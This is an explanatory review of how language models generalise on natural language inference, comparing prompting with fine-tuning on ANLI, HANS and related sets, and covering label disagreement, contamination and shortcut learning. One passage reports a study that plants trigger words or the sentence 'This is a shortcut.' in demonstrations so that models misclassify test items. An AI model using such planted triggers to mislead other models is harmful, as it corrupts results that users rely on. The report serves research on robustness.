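The fine-tuned model and GPT-4o have nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, but on the third round of ANLI the fine-tuned model's accuracy falls by 42.5 points and GPT-4o's by 29.4. The smaller drop doesn't show that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning, because GPT-4o is newer than all 19 fine-tuned models and its eight demonstrations came from ANLI, while the fine-tuned models were trained without ANLI data.

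Mistral-7B's gaps are only 12 to 15 points, but it starts from below 60%. It scored 56.2% on HANS, not far above guessing. Gupta and colleagues didn't consider it a candidate for stress-testing, because a model this inaccurate on ordinary data isn't ready for use. Its low scores may be partly due to the prompt. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) reports that the results of Madaan and colleagues put Mistral 7B at about 67% on MultiNLI, some 7 points higher than Gupta and colleagues measured.

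Fine-tuned models now lose little accuracy when they are tested on a different ordinary NLI dataset. The model that transferred best from SNLI to MultiNLI went from 92.2% to 88.9%, and the best in the other direction went from 91.5% to 90.2%. In 2017, ESIM had lost far more between MultiNLI and SNLI. Large drops now occur mainly on datasets built to be hard. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend stating which kind of out-of-distribution data a study targets, since a low score on a challenge set may be weak evidence of how a model handles a change of topic or genre.

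Some challenge sets are also no longer difficult for fine-tuned models. On the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, the best model scored 85.5%, 6.6 points below its overall SNLI accuracy. HANS is still difficult, since the best accuracy was 98.9% on the part that tests word overlap in general, but only 70.3% and 71.2% on the parts that test unbroken runs of words and complete clauses. The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which can't be right, because the three parts are equally large and no model could have averaged more than about 80%. GPT-4o's 88% with eight demonstrations is therefore higher than the score of any of these fine-tuned models.

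Better training data helps too. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 and crowdworkers produced together. The model scored 92.0% on HANS and 70.1%, 58.9% and 52.7% on the three ANLI rounds. Its ANLI accuracy was about level with GPT-4o's on the first round and 9 points lower on the third. Its in-distribution accuracy was only 78.3%, so it would not have met the 85% requirement.

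### A controlled comparison of prompting and fine-tuning

Comparisons like the one above change both the method and the model. Earlier studies concluded that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning, but most prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3, and fine-tuned one several hundred times smaller. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this confound by applying both methods to the same models with the same number of examples.

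Mosbach and colleagues tested seven sizes of Meta's open OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model got 16 examples from MultiNLI or RTE, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as training data for fine-tuning. The out-of-distribution test was the part of HANS on word overlap. HANS and RTE have only two labels, so they dropped the neutral pairs from MultiNLI. They repeated each experiment with ten different sets of 16 examples, because both methods are sensitive to the choice of examples.

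The two methods gave similar accuracy in-distribution. On HANS, the result depended on the size of the model:

- **Up to 2.7 billion parameters:** average accuracy differed by at most 3 points, and neither method worked well.
- **6.7 and 13 billion:** fine-tuning was ahead by 8 to 12 points.
- **30 billion:** the methods were within 2 points of each other.

The same data can reproduce the older conclusion that prompting does better than fine-tuning, if one ignores model size. After training on RTE, the smallest fine-tuned model scored 11 points lower on HANS than the prompted 30-billion-parameter model, which is 240 times larger. A fine-tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters did slightly better than the prompted one with 30 billion.

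Both methods were also unreliable. With MultiNLI demonstrations, the largest model averaged 71.4% in-distribution but did well on HANS in only 4 of 10 runs. Most of the smaller prompted models scored about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Fine-tuning has the added difficulty of choosing which checkpoint to keep. When Mosbach and colleagues kept the one with the best in-distribution accuracy, only the largest models generalised well to HANS. Smaller models could too, but only when the checkpoint was chosen by its HANS accuracy, which requires labelled data from the challenge set.

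Fine-tuning can also use more examples than fit in a prompt. OPT's prompt is limited to 2,048 tokens, which 32 RTE examples exceed. The larger fine-tuned models kept improving on HANS as the number of training examples rose to 128, while the smallest improved only in-distribution.

This is good evidence that updating a model's weights doesn't by itself make the model less robust. It is weaker evidence about current models or ANLI, because OPT dates from 2022 and is much less capable than GPT-4o, and the experiment's only NLI challenge set was one part of HANS.

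### ANLI scores published in 2026

The newest few-shot ANLI results are for open models from 2024 and 2025. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, November 2026) tested six models on ANLI's third round. Unlike the base models above, all six had been tuned to follow instructions. The paper reports macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the proportion of the label's true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over the three labels. It is usually close to accuracy on a balanced test set, but the two aren't interchangeable.

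| Model | Without demonstrations | Best result with demonstrations | Number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 | 24 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 | not compared here |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 | 55 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 | 1 |

These are each model's best scores across several prompt configurations, so the middle column is somewhat optimistic. Even so, demonstrations added only 2 to 7 points. The larger models already scored about 60 without any, whereas the base models that Madaan and colleagues tested did poorly until they had at least one. Instruction tuning seems to provide much of what the first demonstration gives a base model. Model size made a bigger difference. Without demonstrations, Gemma 3 27B scored 13.5 points higher than Gemma 3 4B, and the gap between the two Qwen 3 sizes was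 the same.

Fine-tuning lets a far smaller model get fairly close to these results. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters) and reached 91.6% on SNLI. After further training on ANLI's training data, the model scored 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3% on the three rounds. Before any fine-tuning, it was at chance on both datasets. Its first-round score matches GPT-4o's with eight demonstrations, and its third-round score is 6 points below GPT-4o's. Because the model had trained on ANLI, its scores don't measure how much accuracy falls from SNLI to an unfamiliar dataset.

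ANLI results for the strongest models of 2026 don't seem to have been published. Dikaios and colleagues describe NLI results for current language models as scarce, and their own November 2026 study covers five small open models and doesn't include ANLI. The scores of 60 to 70% in this section are therefore from 2024 and 2025 models, and the strongest current models could score much higher.

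## Mismatched demonstrations or harder test items

A model may do worse on a new test set because the demonstrations in its prompt suit a different dataset, or because the new items are harder. The accuracy gap alone can't distinguish these cases. Testing the model again with better-matched demonstrations can, because they would restore its accuracy only in the first case.

### Splitting the accuracy gap

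Let $A(s,t)$ be a model's accuracy on test set $t$ when its demonstrations come from source $s$. The accuracy gap is $A(s,s) - A(s,t)$. The extra measurement is $A(t,t)$, the accuracy on the new test set with demonstrations from that set's own training data. Subtracting it and adding it back leaves the gap unchanged:

$$A(s,s) - A(s,t) = \underbrace{[A(s,s) - A(t,t)]}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{[A(t,t) - A(s,t)]}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

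Suppose a model with SNLI demonstrations scores 90% on SNLI and 65% on a challenge set, and that demonstrations from the challenge set would raise the second score to 70%. Mismatched demonstrations then account for 5 points of the 25-point gap, and harder test items account for the other 20.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, use the same quantities under other names. Their "source drop" is the whole gap, their "target drop" is the mismatch, and their "in-domain difference" is the difficulty. They object that most robustness studies report only the source drop. In their example, a model falls from 90% to 75% on a new domain, but would have scored only 70% there if trained on data from that domain. The source drop is 15 points and the target drop is −5, so the original training data did no harm.

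"Difficulty" here means whatever remains when the demonstrations come from the same source as the test set. If those demonstrations are poor, some of the measured difficulty is due to the prompt. This could matter for ANLI, because its training data include pairs with unchecked labels.

### The BOSS results

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports all three measurements for two of the NLI test sets in BOSS, a collection of out-of-distribution tests for five language tasks. The source dataset was MultiNLI. The table gives the accuracies from the June 2023 preprint for two OpenAI models of the time, and the split calculated from them.

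| Model and test set | $A(s,s)$ | $A(s,t)$ | $A(t,t)$ | Gap | Difficulty | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, ANLI | 71.21 | 50.88 | 49.91 | 20.33 | 21.30 | −0.97 |
| text-davinci-003, WANLI | 71.21 | 53.32 | 53.06 | 17.89 | 18.15 | −0.26 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, ANLI | 68.12 | 49.47 | 49.72 | 18.65 | 18.40 | 0.25 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, WANLI | 68.12 | 49.47 | 49.46 | 18.65 | 18.66 | −0.01 |

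Practically all of the gap is difficulty. MultiNLI demonstrations worked about as well on ANLI as ANLI's own did. The small negative values don't mean that they worked better, since even on all 3,200 ANLI test pairs, a single accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 points. (A third model, LLaMA-7B, scored about 33% on ANLI with either set of demonstrations, which is chance, so its split is uninformative.)

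The zero-shot scores support the same conclusion. Without demonstrations, text-davinci-003 scored 69.74% on MultiNLI and 48.44% on ANLI, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 68.78% and 46.84%. Mismatched demonstrations can't explain these gaps of 21.30 and 21.94 points, which are slightly larger than the gaps with demonstrations. ANLI's own demonstrations raised the zero-shot scores by only 1.5 and 2.9 points, so the models missed only a small gain when they were given mismatched ones instead.

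The way BOSS was built probably makes it harder than usual to separate the effect of mismatched demonstrations from that of harder test items. For each task, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the source dataset and gave priority to the candidate test sets on which its accuracy dropped most, which selects hard datasets as readily as mismatched ones.

Fine-tuning on the wrong dataset lowers accuracy much more. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 92.6% on SNLI and 47.6% on ANLI's first round. Trained on ANLI alone, it reached 71.3% on that round. Of the 45.0-point gap, 21.3 points therefore come from harder test items and 23.7 from mismatched training data. Calderon and colleagues suggest that prompting makes a model depend less on its source data because it doesn't update the weights.

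Their own few-shot NLI experiment used four demonstrations and three MultiNLI genres, each serving as both source and test set. Demonstrations from another genre lowered F1 by an average of 1.0 point for GPT-4 and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. Drops for individual pairs of genres could be much larger. GPT-3.5's largest source drop was 16.4 points, but its largest target drop was 7.2. On average across the few-shot models, differences in difficulty accounted for 80% of the variation in the source drop.

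In a design like this, differences in difficulty cancel out of the averages. If travel guides are 5 points harder than fiction, that difference lowers the score by 5 points when moving from fiction to travel guides and raises it by 5 when moving the other way. The differences don't cancel when every test set is harder than the source, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that studies based on challenge sets make models look less robust than they are.

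### ANLI with demonstrations from SNLI

The two main studies of explanations in prompts, by He and colleagues and by Honda and Oka, used SNLI demonstrations for most NLI test sets but demonstrations from ANLI's own training data for ANLI. The fall from SNLI to ANLI in their main results is therefore $A(s,s) - A(t,t)$, which measures the difference in difficulty without any mismatch. For example, GPT-4o's 20-point fall from SNLI to ANLI's first round isn't evidence that SNLI demonstrations lowered its accuracy. Its 13-point fall from SNLI to PISP could be partly due to mismatch, but PISP has no training set with which to measure that part.

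An additional experiment by He and colleagues provides the missing figure for one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They tested it on the first two ANLI rounds with SNLI demonstrations and compared the results with those from ANLI demonstrations.

| ANLI round | SNLI test, SNLI demonstrations | ANLI test, SNLI demonstrations | ANLI test, ANLI demonstrations | Gap | Difficulty | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
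| R1 | 71.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 | 19.3 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| R2 | 71.9 | 43.9 | 51.7 | 28.0 | 20.2 | 7.8 |

Here mismatched demonstrations account for half the gap on the first round and more than a quarter on the second, whereas BOSS found that they contributed almost nothing for a model of the same name. Hatanpää and colleagues also report a real drop from shifted demonstrations, so the result is hard to dismiss as a fluke.

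The disagreement most likely comes from the source dataset of the demonstrations. MultiNLI's premises are longer than SNLI's photo captions and come from ten genres, so MultiNLI demonstrations look more like ANLI. The model versions probably differed too, since He and colleagues used the version of GPT-3.5-turbo from 13 June 2023 and the BOSS preprint is dated six days earlier. The prompts also differed. Testing SNLI and MultiNLI demonstrations with one model on the same ANLI items would show whether the source dataset explains the disagreement.

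The mismatch also seems to lower accuracy only when demonstrations with short captions are used for long passages, and not the other way around. When He and colleagues used ANLI demonstrations, which have long passages, on PICD, which consists of SNLI test pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 64.1%, compared with 64.0% with SNLI demonstrations. On NaN the scores were 69.4% and 70.0%. Adding a written explanation to each demonstration cut the accuracy gap from mismatch on ANLI to 3.5 points on the first round and 1.2 on the second.

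### Is ANLI out-of-distribution for its own demonstrations?

Honda and Oka used ANLI demonstrations because ANLI and SNLI premises differ greatly in length. In the samples that Nie and colleagues analysed, 98% to 100% of ANLI passages had more than 20 words, compared with 14% of SNLI premises. Honda and Oka wanted to measure robustness to changes that people hardly notice, and a switch from captions to long passages is easy to notice. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo suggest that they were right to worry about the difference in length.

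Without that shift, their case for calling ANLI out-of-distribution rests on differences between collection rounds and between annotators. All of their ANLI demonstrations come from the first round, so the argument about rounds doesn't apply to that round. It is strong for the third round, which has new genres, but weaker for the second, which, like the first, uses Wikipedia passages.

The remaining possible explanation is the difference in annotators. Fine-tuned models score 3 to 5 points lower on examples by unfamiliar annotators, but eight demonstrations give a model far less opportunity to learn an annotator's style.

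A better argument, which Honda and Oka don't make, is that most first-round training pairs failed to fool BERT, unlike the test pairs, so there is an adversarial shift within a single round. But the shift is towards harder items of the same type, which counts as difficulty under the formula above. The first-round scores are therefore best read as measuring how well a model handles hard items with suitable demonstrations.

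### Why the items are harder

Length alone probably explains only a little. Nie and colleagues report that a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER scores about 88% on the stress test that pads each premise, compared with about 91% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. But a model can safely ignore padding, while an ANLI passage may spread the relevant facts over several sentences.

More than half of ANLI's pairs also require outside knowledge or a sense of what is plausible. In one round 3 item, a news report describes a motorcyclist who hit a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The official label is entailment, because lampposts don't normally move. The model answered neutral, as might a person who thinks only the text should count.

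Using outside knowledge can also lead a model to an answer that is marked wrong. Honda and Oka describe a case in which GPT-4o concluded that a film wasn't in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film. They consider the inference reasonable, but it contradicted the official label. Some of ANLI's difficulty may therefore come from having to guess how much background knowledge an annotator allowed.

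Selecting items that a model got wrong makes a test harder, but it also increases the share of mislabeled items. If an annotator writes a hypothesis that doesn't fit the target label and the model answers correctly, the procedure initially counts the answer as a model error. Nie and colleagues found that the model's answer differed from the writer's label on 29.7% of round 1 hypotheses, but human checkers confirmed a model error on only 18.3% of all round 1 hypotheses. In later rounds, the checks eliminated about half of the apparent errors, lowering the error rate from 16.6% to 8.1% in round 2 and from 17.5% to 8.6% in round 3.

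### Labels on which people disagree

The checks seem to have caught most of the bad labels. An expert who read 500 development pairs from each round flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.74, 0.67 and 0.68 for the three test sets, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. This comparison somewhat favors ANLI, because its test sets contain only pairs that had already passed the checks. Even if a model got every debatable item wrong, 3% to 4% is far too little to explain a 20-point difference from SNLI.

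The problem may be larger in Honda and Oka's ANLI scores, which come from what they call "hard subsets". They describe these as pairs whose labels a third annotator had verified, to ensure reliability. But under ANLI's rules, a third person judged a pair only if the first two checkers disagreed. If the description is accurate, the subsets contain the pairs with the most disputed labels.

The size of the subsets can be inferred from the published scores. Every round 1 accuracy corresponds to a whole number of correct answers over four runs of 260 pairs, and the scores for rounds 2 and 3 fit 328 and 380 pairs. Those sizes are between a quarter and a third of each test set, a plausible share for pairs that needed a tie-break. The effect on accuracy may be modest, since Phi-4 scored 61.3% on the round 3 subset, close to the best macro-F1 of 63.9 that Perez and colleagues obtained from the same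 model on round 3.

Honda and Oka took these files from the ones He and colleagues published, so the earlier study probably used the same pairs. Its estimates of mismatch would then be fairly rough, since an accuracy of 60% on 260 pairs has a standard error of 3 points.

Much better evidence on disagreement exists for SNLI and MultiNLI. ChaosNLI, a dataset from 2020, has 100 new human labels for each of about 1,500 pairs from each of them. Madaan and colleagues replaced the official labels of these pairs with the majority choice of the 100 people, which changed 25% of the SNLI labels and 32% of the MultiNLI labels. They then scored their six base models again:

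| Model | MultiNLI, official labels | MultiNLI, new majority | SNLI, official labels | SNLI, new majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.8 |

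The new labels raised these models' average accuracy by about 4 points on MultiNLI and by less than 1 on SNLI. Llama 3.1 405B gained on both, so some of its apparent errors were cases where it agreed with most people and the official label didn't. But it still scored below 70%, far below its accuracy on the full datasets. The ChaosNLI pairs are evidently much harder than average, so the change in a quarter of their SNLI labels doesn't imply that a quarter of all SNLI labels would change.

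In some of the 40 MultiNLI errors that Madaan and colleagues read by hand, the official label is in the minority. In one pair, the speaker had thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. The official label is neutral, but Llama 3.1 405B answered entailment, as did 66 of 100 people. For another pair, the model was marked correct for answering contradiction, which 40 people chose, although 48 chose entailment.

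To see how accuracy varies with disagreement, they grouped the pairs by the entropy of the human labels:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the share of people who chose label $y$. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes are evenly split. Llama 3.1 405B was often nearly perfect on the low-entropy pairs, and its accuracy fell steadily as entropy rose. The 8-billion-parameter model showed a weaker version of this trend, since it also made many mistakes on pairs that people found clear.

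Madaan and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model gave to the three labels with the proportions of people who chose each label. Larger models came closer to the human proportions, but all the models remained much further away than a second group of people would be. A model's confidence therefore poorly predicts how people would divide on a disputed pair.

None of these 100-label comparisons includes ANLI, so they can't show how many of a model's ANLI errors are disputes about labels. They are more informative about the SNLI and MultiNLI side of the gap, where disputed labels lower accuracy.

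### Contamination

If a model memorised more of SNLI than of ANLI during pretraining, the measured difficulty is too high. The estimate of mismatch is less vulnerable to memorisation because it compares two prompts on the same test set, where memorised answers should raise both scores by about the same amount.

Madaan and colleagues found that overlap with pretraining text had almost no effect on SNLI and MultiNLI accuracy, but their check depends on how much overlap counts as contamination. They scored each test item by the percentage of its tokens that belong to an eight-token run also found in the pretraining text, and treated items above a threshold as contaminated. If a model scored 80% on all items and 77% on the clean ones, the estimated gain from contamination would be 3 points. They repeated this at many thresholds because a low one flags items that share only a common phrase with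 the pretraining text, while a high one can miss items that overlap only in part.

HANS had hardly any overlap. For ANLI, the estimated gain rose sharply at the lowest threshold but changed erratically as items returned to the clean set. They attribute the jump to the very small number of clean items. The evidence for SNLI and MultiNLI comes mainly from the larger of their two models, because the smaller one stayed at chance and so had no high score that contamination could explain.

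When a model's pretraining data is secret, researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in its output. He et al. joined the premise and hypothesis of each test item, gave a model the first part and checked whether it could reproduce the rest exactly. Fewer than 0.001% of items passed for any dataset or model, which means none in a test set of 1,000 pairs. Word-for-word memorisation is therefore unlikely, but a model may still have memorised the label of a pair it can't reproduce, or learned the dataset's patterns from training on thousands of SNLI pairs.

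Yuan and colleagues warn that nobody knows which datasets are out-of-distribution for a large language model. A dataset that differs completely from the demonstrations may still be familiar from pretraining, so a good score on it could reflect memory as well as generalisation. They regard only a shift in time as certain, and so call for test data published after a model's pretraining data were collected. SNLI and ANLI date from 2015 and 2019, too early to meet that condition for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or any newer model.

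## How demonstrations can lead a model to the wrong rule

A handful of labelled pairs can fit more than one rule. In the invented prompt below, 1 means that the hypothesis follows from the premise and 0 means that it doesn't:

```
Premise: The tall waiter dropped a tray of glasses.
Hypothesis: The waiter dropped a tray.
Label: 1

Premise: The choir sang two songs and left.
Hypothesis: The audience enjoyed the concert.
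Label: 0

Premise: The old sailor sold his boat in March.
Hypothesis: The sailor sold his boat.
Label: 1

Premise: The train to Leeds was an hour late.
Hypothesis: A passenger missed her meeting.
Label: 0

Premise: The judge near the lawyers smiled.
Hypothesis: The lawyers smiled.
Label:
```

All four labels are correct, but they also fit a simpler rule: answer 1 whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. In the last pair, the judge is the only person the premise describes as smiling, so the correct answer is 0, but a model that learned the overlap rule would answer 1.

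### Which rule models prefer

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts of this kind from MultiNLI. They merged neutral and contradiction into one label and wrote the labels as 1 and 0, so that the label words wouldn't give away the task. Call the true rule $h_1$ and the shortcut $h_2$. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, on which the rules agree. The 1,200 test items were pairs on which they disagree. The measure is the share of the test items $T$ on which the model's prediction $f(x)$ follows the shortcut:

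$$h_2\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h_2(x)]$$

A score of 70% means the model followed the shortcut on 70% of the items and the true rule on the other 30%. At 50%, it has no preference. The two models were davinci (the base version of GPT-3) and text-davinci-002 (a later OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions).

| Shortcut | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
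| Genre (government or fiction) | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Genre (government or telephone) | 89.1% | 39.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |
| Hypothesis longer or shorter than premise | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation word in hypothesis | 41.9% | 34.7% |

Davinci sorted the pairs by genre almost 90% of the time. Text-davinci-002 followed entailment more often than any shortcut, but still followed word overlap on 39% of the items where overlap gives the wrong answer.

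Counterexamples in the prompt helped only somewhat, even though they logically rule out the shortcut. When Si and colleagues replaced half of the demonstrations with items on which the shortcut fails, agreement with the true rule rose from 39.5% to 52.4% for davinci and from 59.1% to 68.5% for text-davinci-002, averaged over NLI, question answering and toxicity detection. An ordinary NLI prompt is less ambiguous than these prompts because its labels indicate the task.

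### HANS with MultiNLI demonstrations

*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on 600 items from HANS, the word-overlap challenge set. Half of the items were entailments. The prompt contained eight ordinary demonstrations, which were MultiNLI pairs with yes-or-no answers. A second version added step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), with each demonstration describing the grammatical roles of the main words before giving the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

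| Model | Entailment | Non-entailment | Entailment, with reasoning | Non-entailment, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 56 | 82 | 99 | 2 |
| code-davinci-002 | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72 | 91 | 97 | 57 |
| text-davinci-003 | 97 | 70 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82 | 39 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
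| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

A model that relied entirely on overlap would score 100% on entailments and 0% on non-entailments. With plain demonstrations, most of the models show some of this pattern, scoring higher on entailments than on non-entailments. Size doesn't explain which models show it most strongly. Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, did far worse on non-entailments than CodeLlama, a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with further training on code.

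The models mostly avoided the crudest form of the shortcut, scoring 78% to 99% on non-entailments that only rearrange the premise's words. They scored 27% to 86% when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, as in the judge example, and 3% to 88% when it was a complete clause from the premise. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 94%, 48% and 49% on the three types.

The demonstrations probably didn't teach the models this rule. By McCoy and colleagues' count, only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs have complete overlap, so a random set of eight contains one about 5% of the time. High but incomplete overlap is more common and could still suggest the rule, but much of the preference probably came from pretraining. In another task from the same paper, turning statements into questions, the typical error was to move whichever auxiliary verb wasn't negated, such as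 "has" instead of "hasn't". The demonstrations didn't support that rule, since half of their verbs were negative.

Models pretrained on a lot of code generalised better on the question task, where two rules fit the demonstrations. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the wrong one moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. They give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", where the first auxiliary belongs to the inner clause. CodeLlama beat a Llama 2 model twice its size, and code-davinci-002 beat the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Mueller and colleagues suggest that training on nested code might teach a model to track nested sentences. On HANS, however, code gave no clear advantage, and CodeLlama and Llama 2 were within a point of each other on non-entailments. The CodeLlama model was also instruction-tuned,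 so comparing it with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of code.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on non-entailments for eight of the ten models. It raised that accuracy by 7 points for Flan-PaLM and 10 for CodeLlama, but CodeLlama lost 21 points on entailments, so only Flan-PaLM improved overall. In the question task, reasoning tended to help with sentences like the demonstrations, but not with sentences on which the rules give different answers.

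The reasoning itself could be wrong. In a sample output, the model wrongly names the actor as the subject of the hypothesis "The lawyer advised the actor" before answering yes. The reasoning format only lists grammatical roles, so the result may not extend to freer reasoning or to newer models trained to reason before answering.

### Shortcuts planted in the demonstrations

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, showed that demonstrations can also create a new shortcut. In a prompt with four demonstrations, they added a trigger to the end of those with one particular label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test items with the other label, so a model that associated it with the first label would get them wrong.

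OPT-13B normally classified 96.0% of one set of movie reviews correctly as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell by 20.6 points with the trigger word and by 33.7 points with the trigger sentence. On another set of reviews, GPT-2 Large fell from 63.5% to 22.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The trigger alone doesn't explain these losses, because adding it only to the demonstrations or only to the test items usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Putting the trigger in one of eight demonstrations was enough to cause a large drop.

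Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results are mixed. Across three review datasets, the word trigger lowered the four OPT models' scores by an average of 9.9, 6.1, 8.8 and 20.2 points, from the smallest model to the largest, so only the largest stands out. The sentence trigger lowered scores by about 30 to 34 points at every size. They left out NLI because in-context learning was still poor at it, so these results don't show how strongly a cue like "nobody" would mislead a model on SNLI.

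Natural NLI demonstrations seem to do much less harm. *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned Alpaca versions. It compared MultiNLI demonstrations with demonstrations from HANS or ANLI on the same adversarial test items. If the models were learning MultiNLI's shortcuts from the prompt, adversarial demonstrations should have made them much more accurate. The choice of demonstrations made only a small difference, whereas RoBERTa models did much better after fine-tuning on adversarial data.

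### What models learn from the labels

There is a more basic reason to doubt that demonstrations teach a rule, right or wrong. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models demonstrations with random labels and found that they did nearly as well as with correct ones. They tested six language models, up to the size of GPT-3, on 26 datasets with 16 demonstrations. Each model was scored in two ways: "direct", by the probability of the label given the text, and "channel", by the probability of the text given the label. To find out what else the demonstrations contribute, they changed other parts one at a time:

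| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Random labels instead of correct ones | Drop of 0 to 5 points |
| Random sentences from an unrelated corpus instead of the task's texts | Drop of 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words as labels | Drop of 5 to 16 points (direct); 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

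On this account, a model learns to do the task during pretraining, and demonstrations mostly show it the kind of input text, the available labels and the answer format.

Demonstrations from another dataset can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct, because their texts still differ from the test items. This would explain why SNLI demonstrations lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on ANLI and MultiNLI demonstrations didn't. This explanation is only suggestive, since Min and colleagues used random sentences, a much more drastic change than swapping one NLI dataset for another.

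*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalysed the experiments and found that models were sensitive to the labels in some settings, so labels matter more than these averages suggest. Min and colleagues themselves report a drop of nearly 14 points for one model on one dataset.

Model size accounts for part of the disagreement. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed every label in the demonstrations but kept the correct labels for scoring. A model that scores 90% with correct demonstrations should stay at 90% if it ignores their labels and fall to 10% if it follows the reversed labels perfectly. Text-davinci-002's average accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across several two-label tasks, including the NLI dataset RTE. Smaller models' accuracy hardly changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

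The same paper replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which a model can interpret only from the demonstrations. On RTE, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters scored around chance, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored well above it. Learning what entailment is from examples alone was evidently hard for models of that period.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes recognising a familiar task from learning a new pairing of texts and labels. It found that learning improved with model size and more demonstrations, but recognition didn't. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), reversing the labels usually made the LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models still have trouble following reversed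 labels. Its tests include three-label NLI with entailment renamed neutral, neutral renamed contradiction and contradiction renamed entailment.

A larger model can therefore gain more from good demonstrations, but misleading ones can probably harm it more. Instruction tuning seems to limit this harm when the labels are ordinary words. When all the labels were reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance.

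### Label bias

A model can also favour a label regardless of the test item. One cause is an uneven mix of labels in the prompt. If six of eight demonstrations are labelled "entailment", the model may give that answer too often. Eight demonstrations can't be split equally among three labels. Models also tend to favour labels near the end of the prompt, and may assign some label words a higher probability to begin with.

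Suppose that, given a blank test item, a model would assign 60% to entailment, 25% to neutral and 15% to contradiction. A real item then doubles the weight of neutral relative to the other two. The probabilities become 48%, 40% and 12%, so the model still answers entailment, although the item itself favoured neutral. (Calibration tries to estimate this initial preference and remove it.)

Models differ a lot in how much a skewed prompt affects them. *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (2023) found that some open models were about 90% robust to the skew and others much less so, depending on the task. Larger models and more detailed instructions improved robustness.

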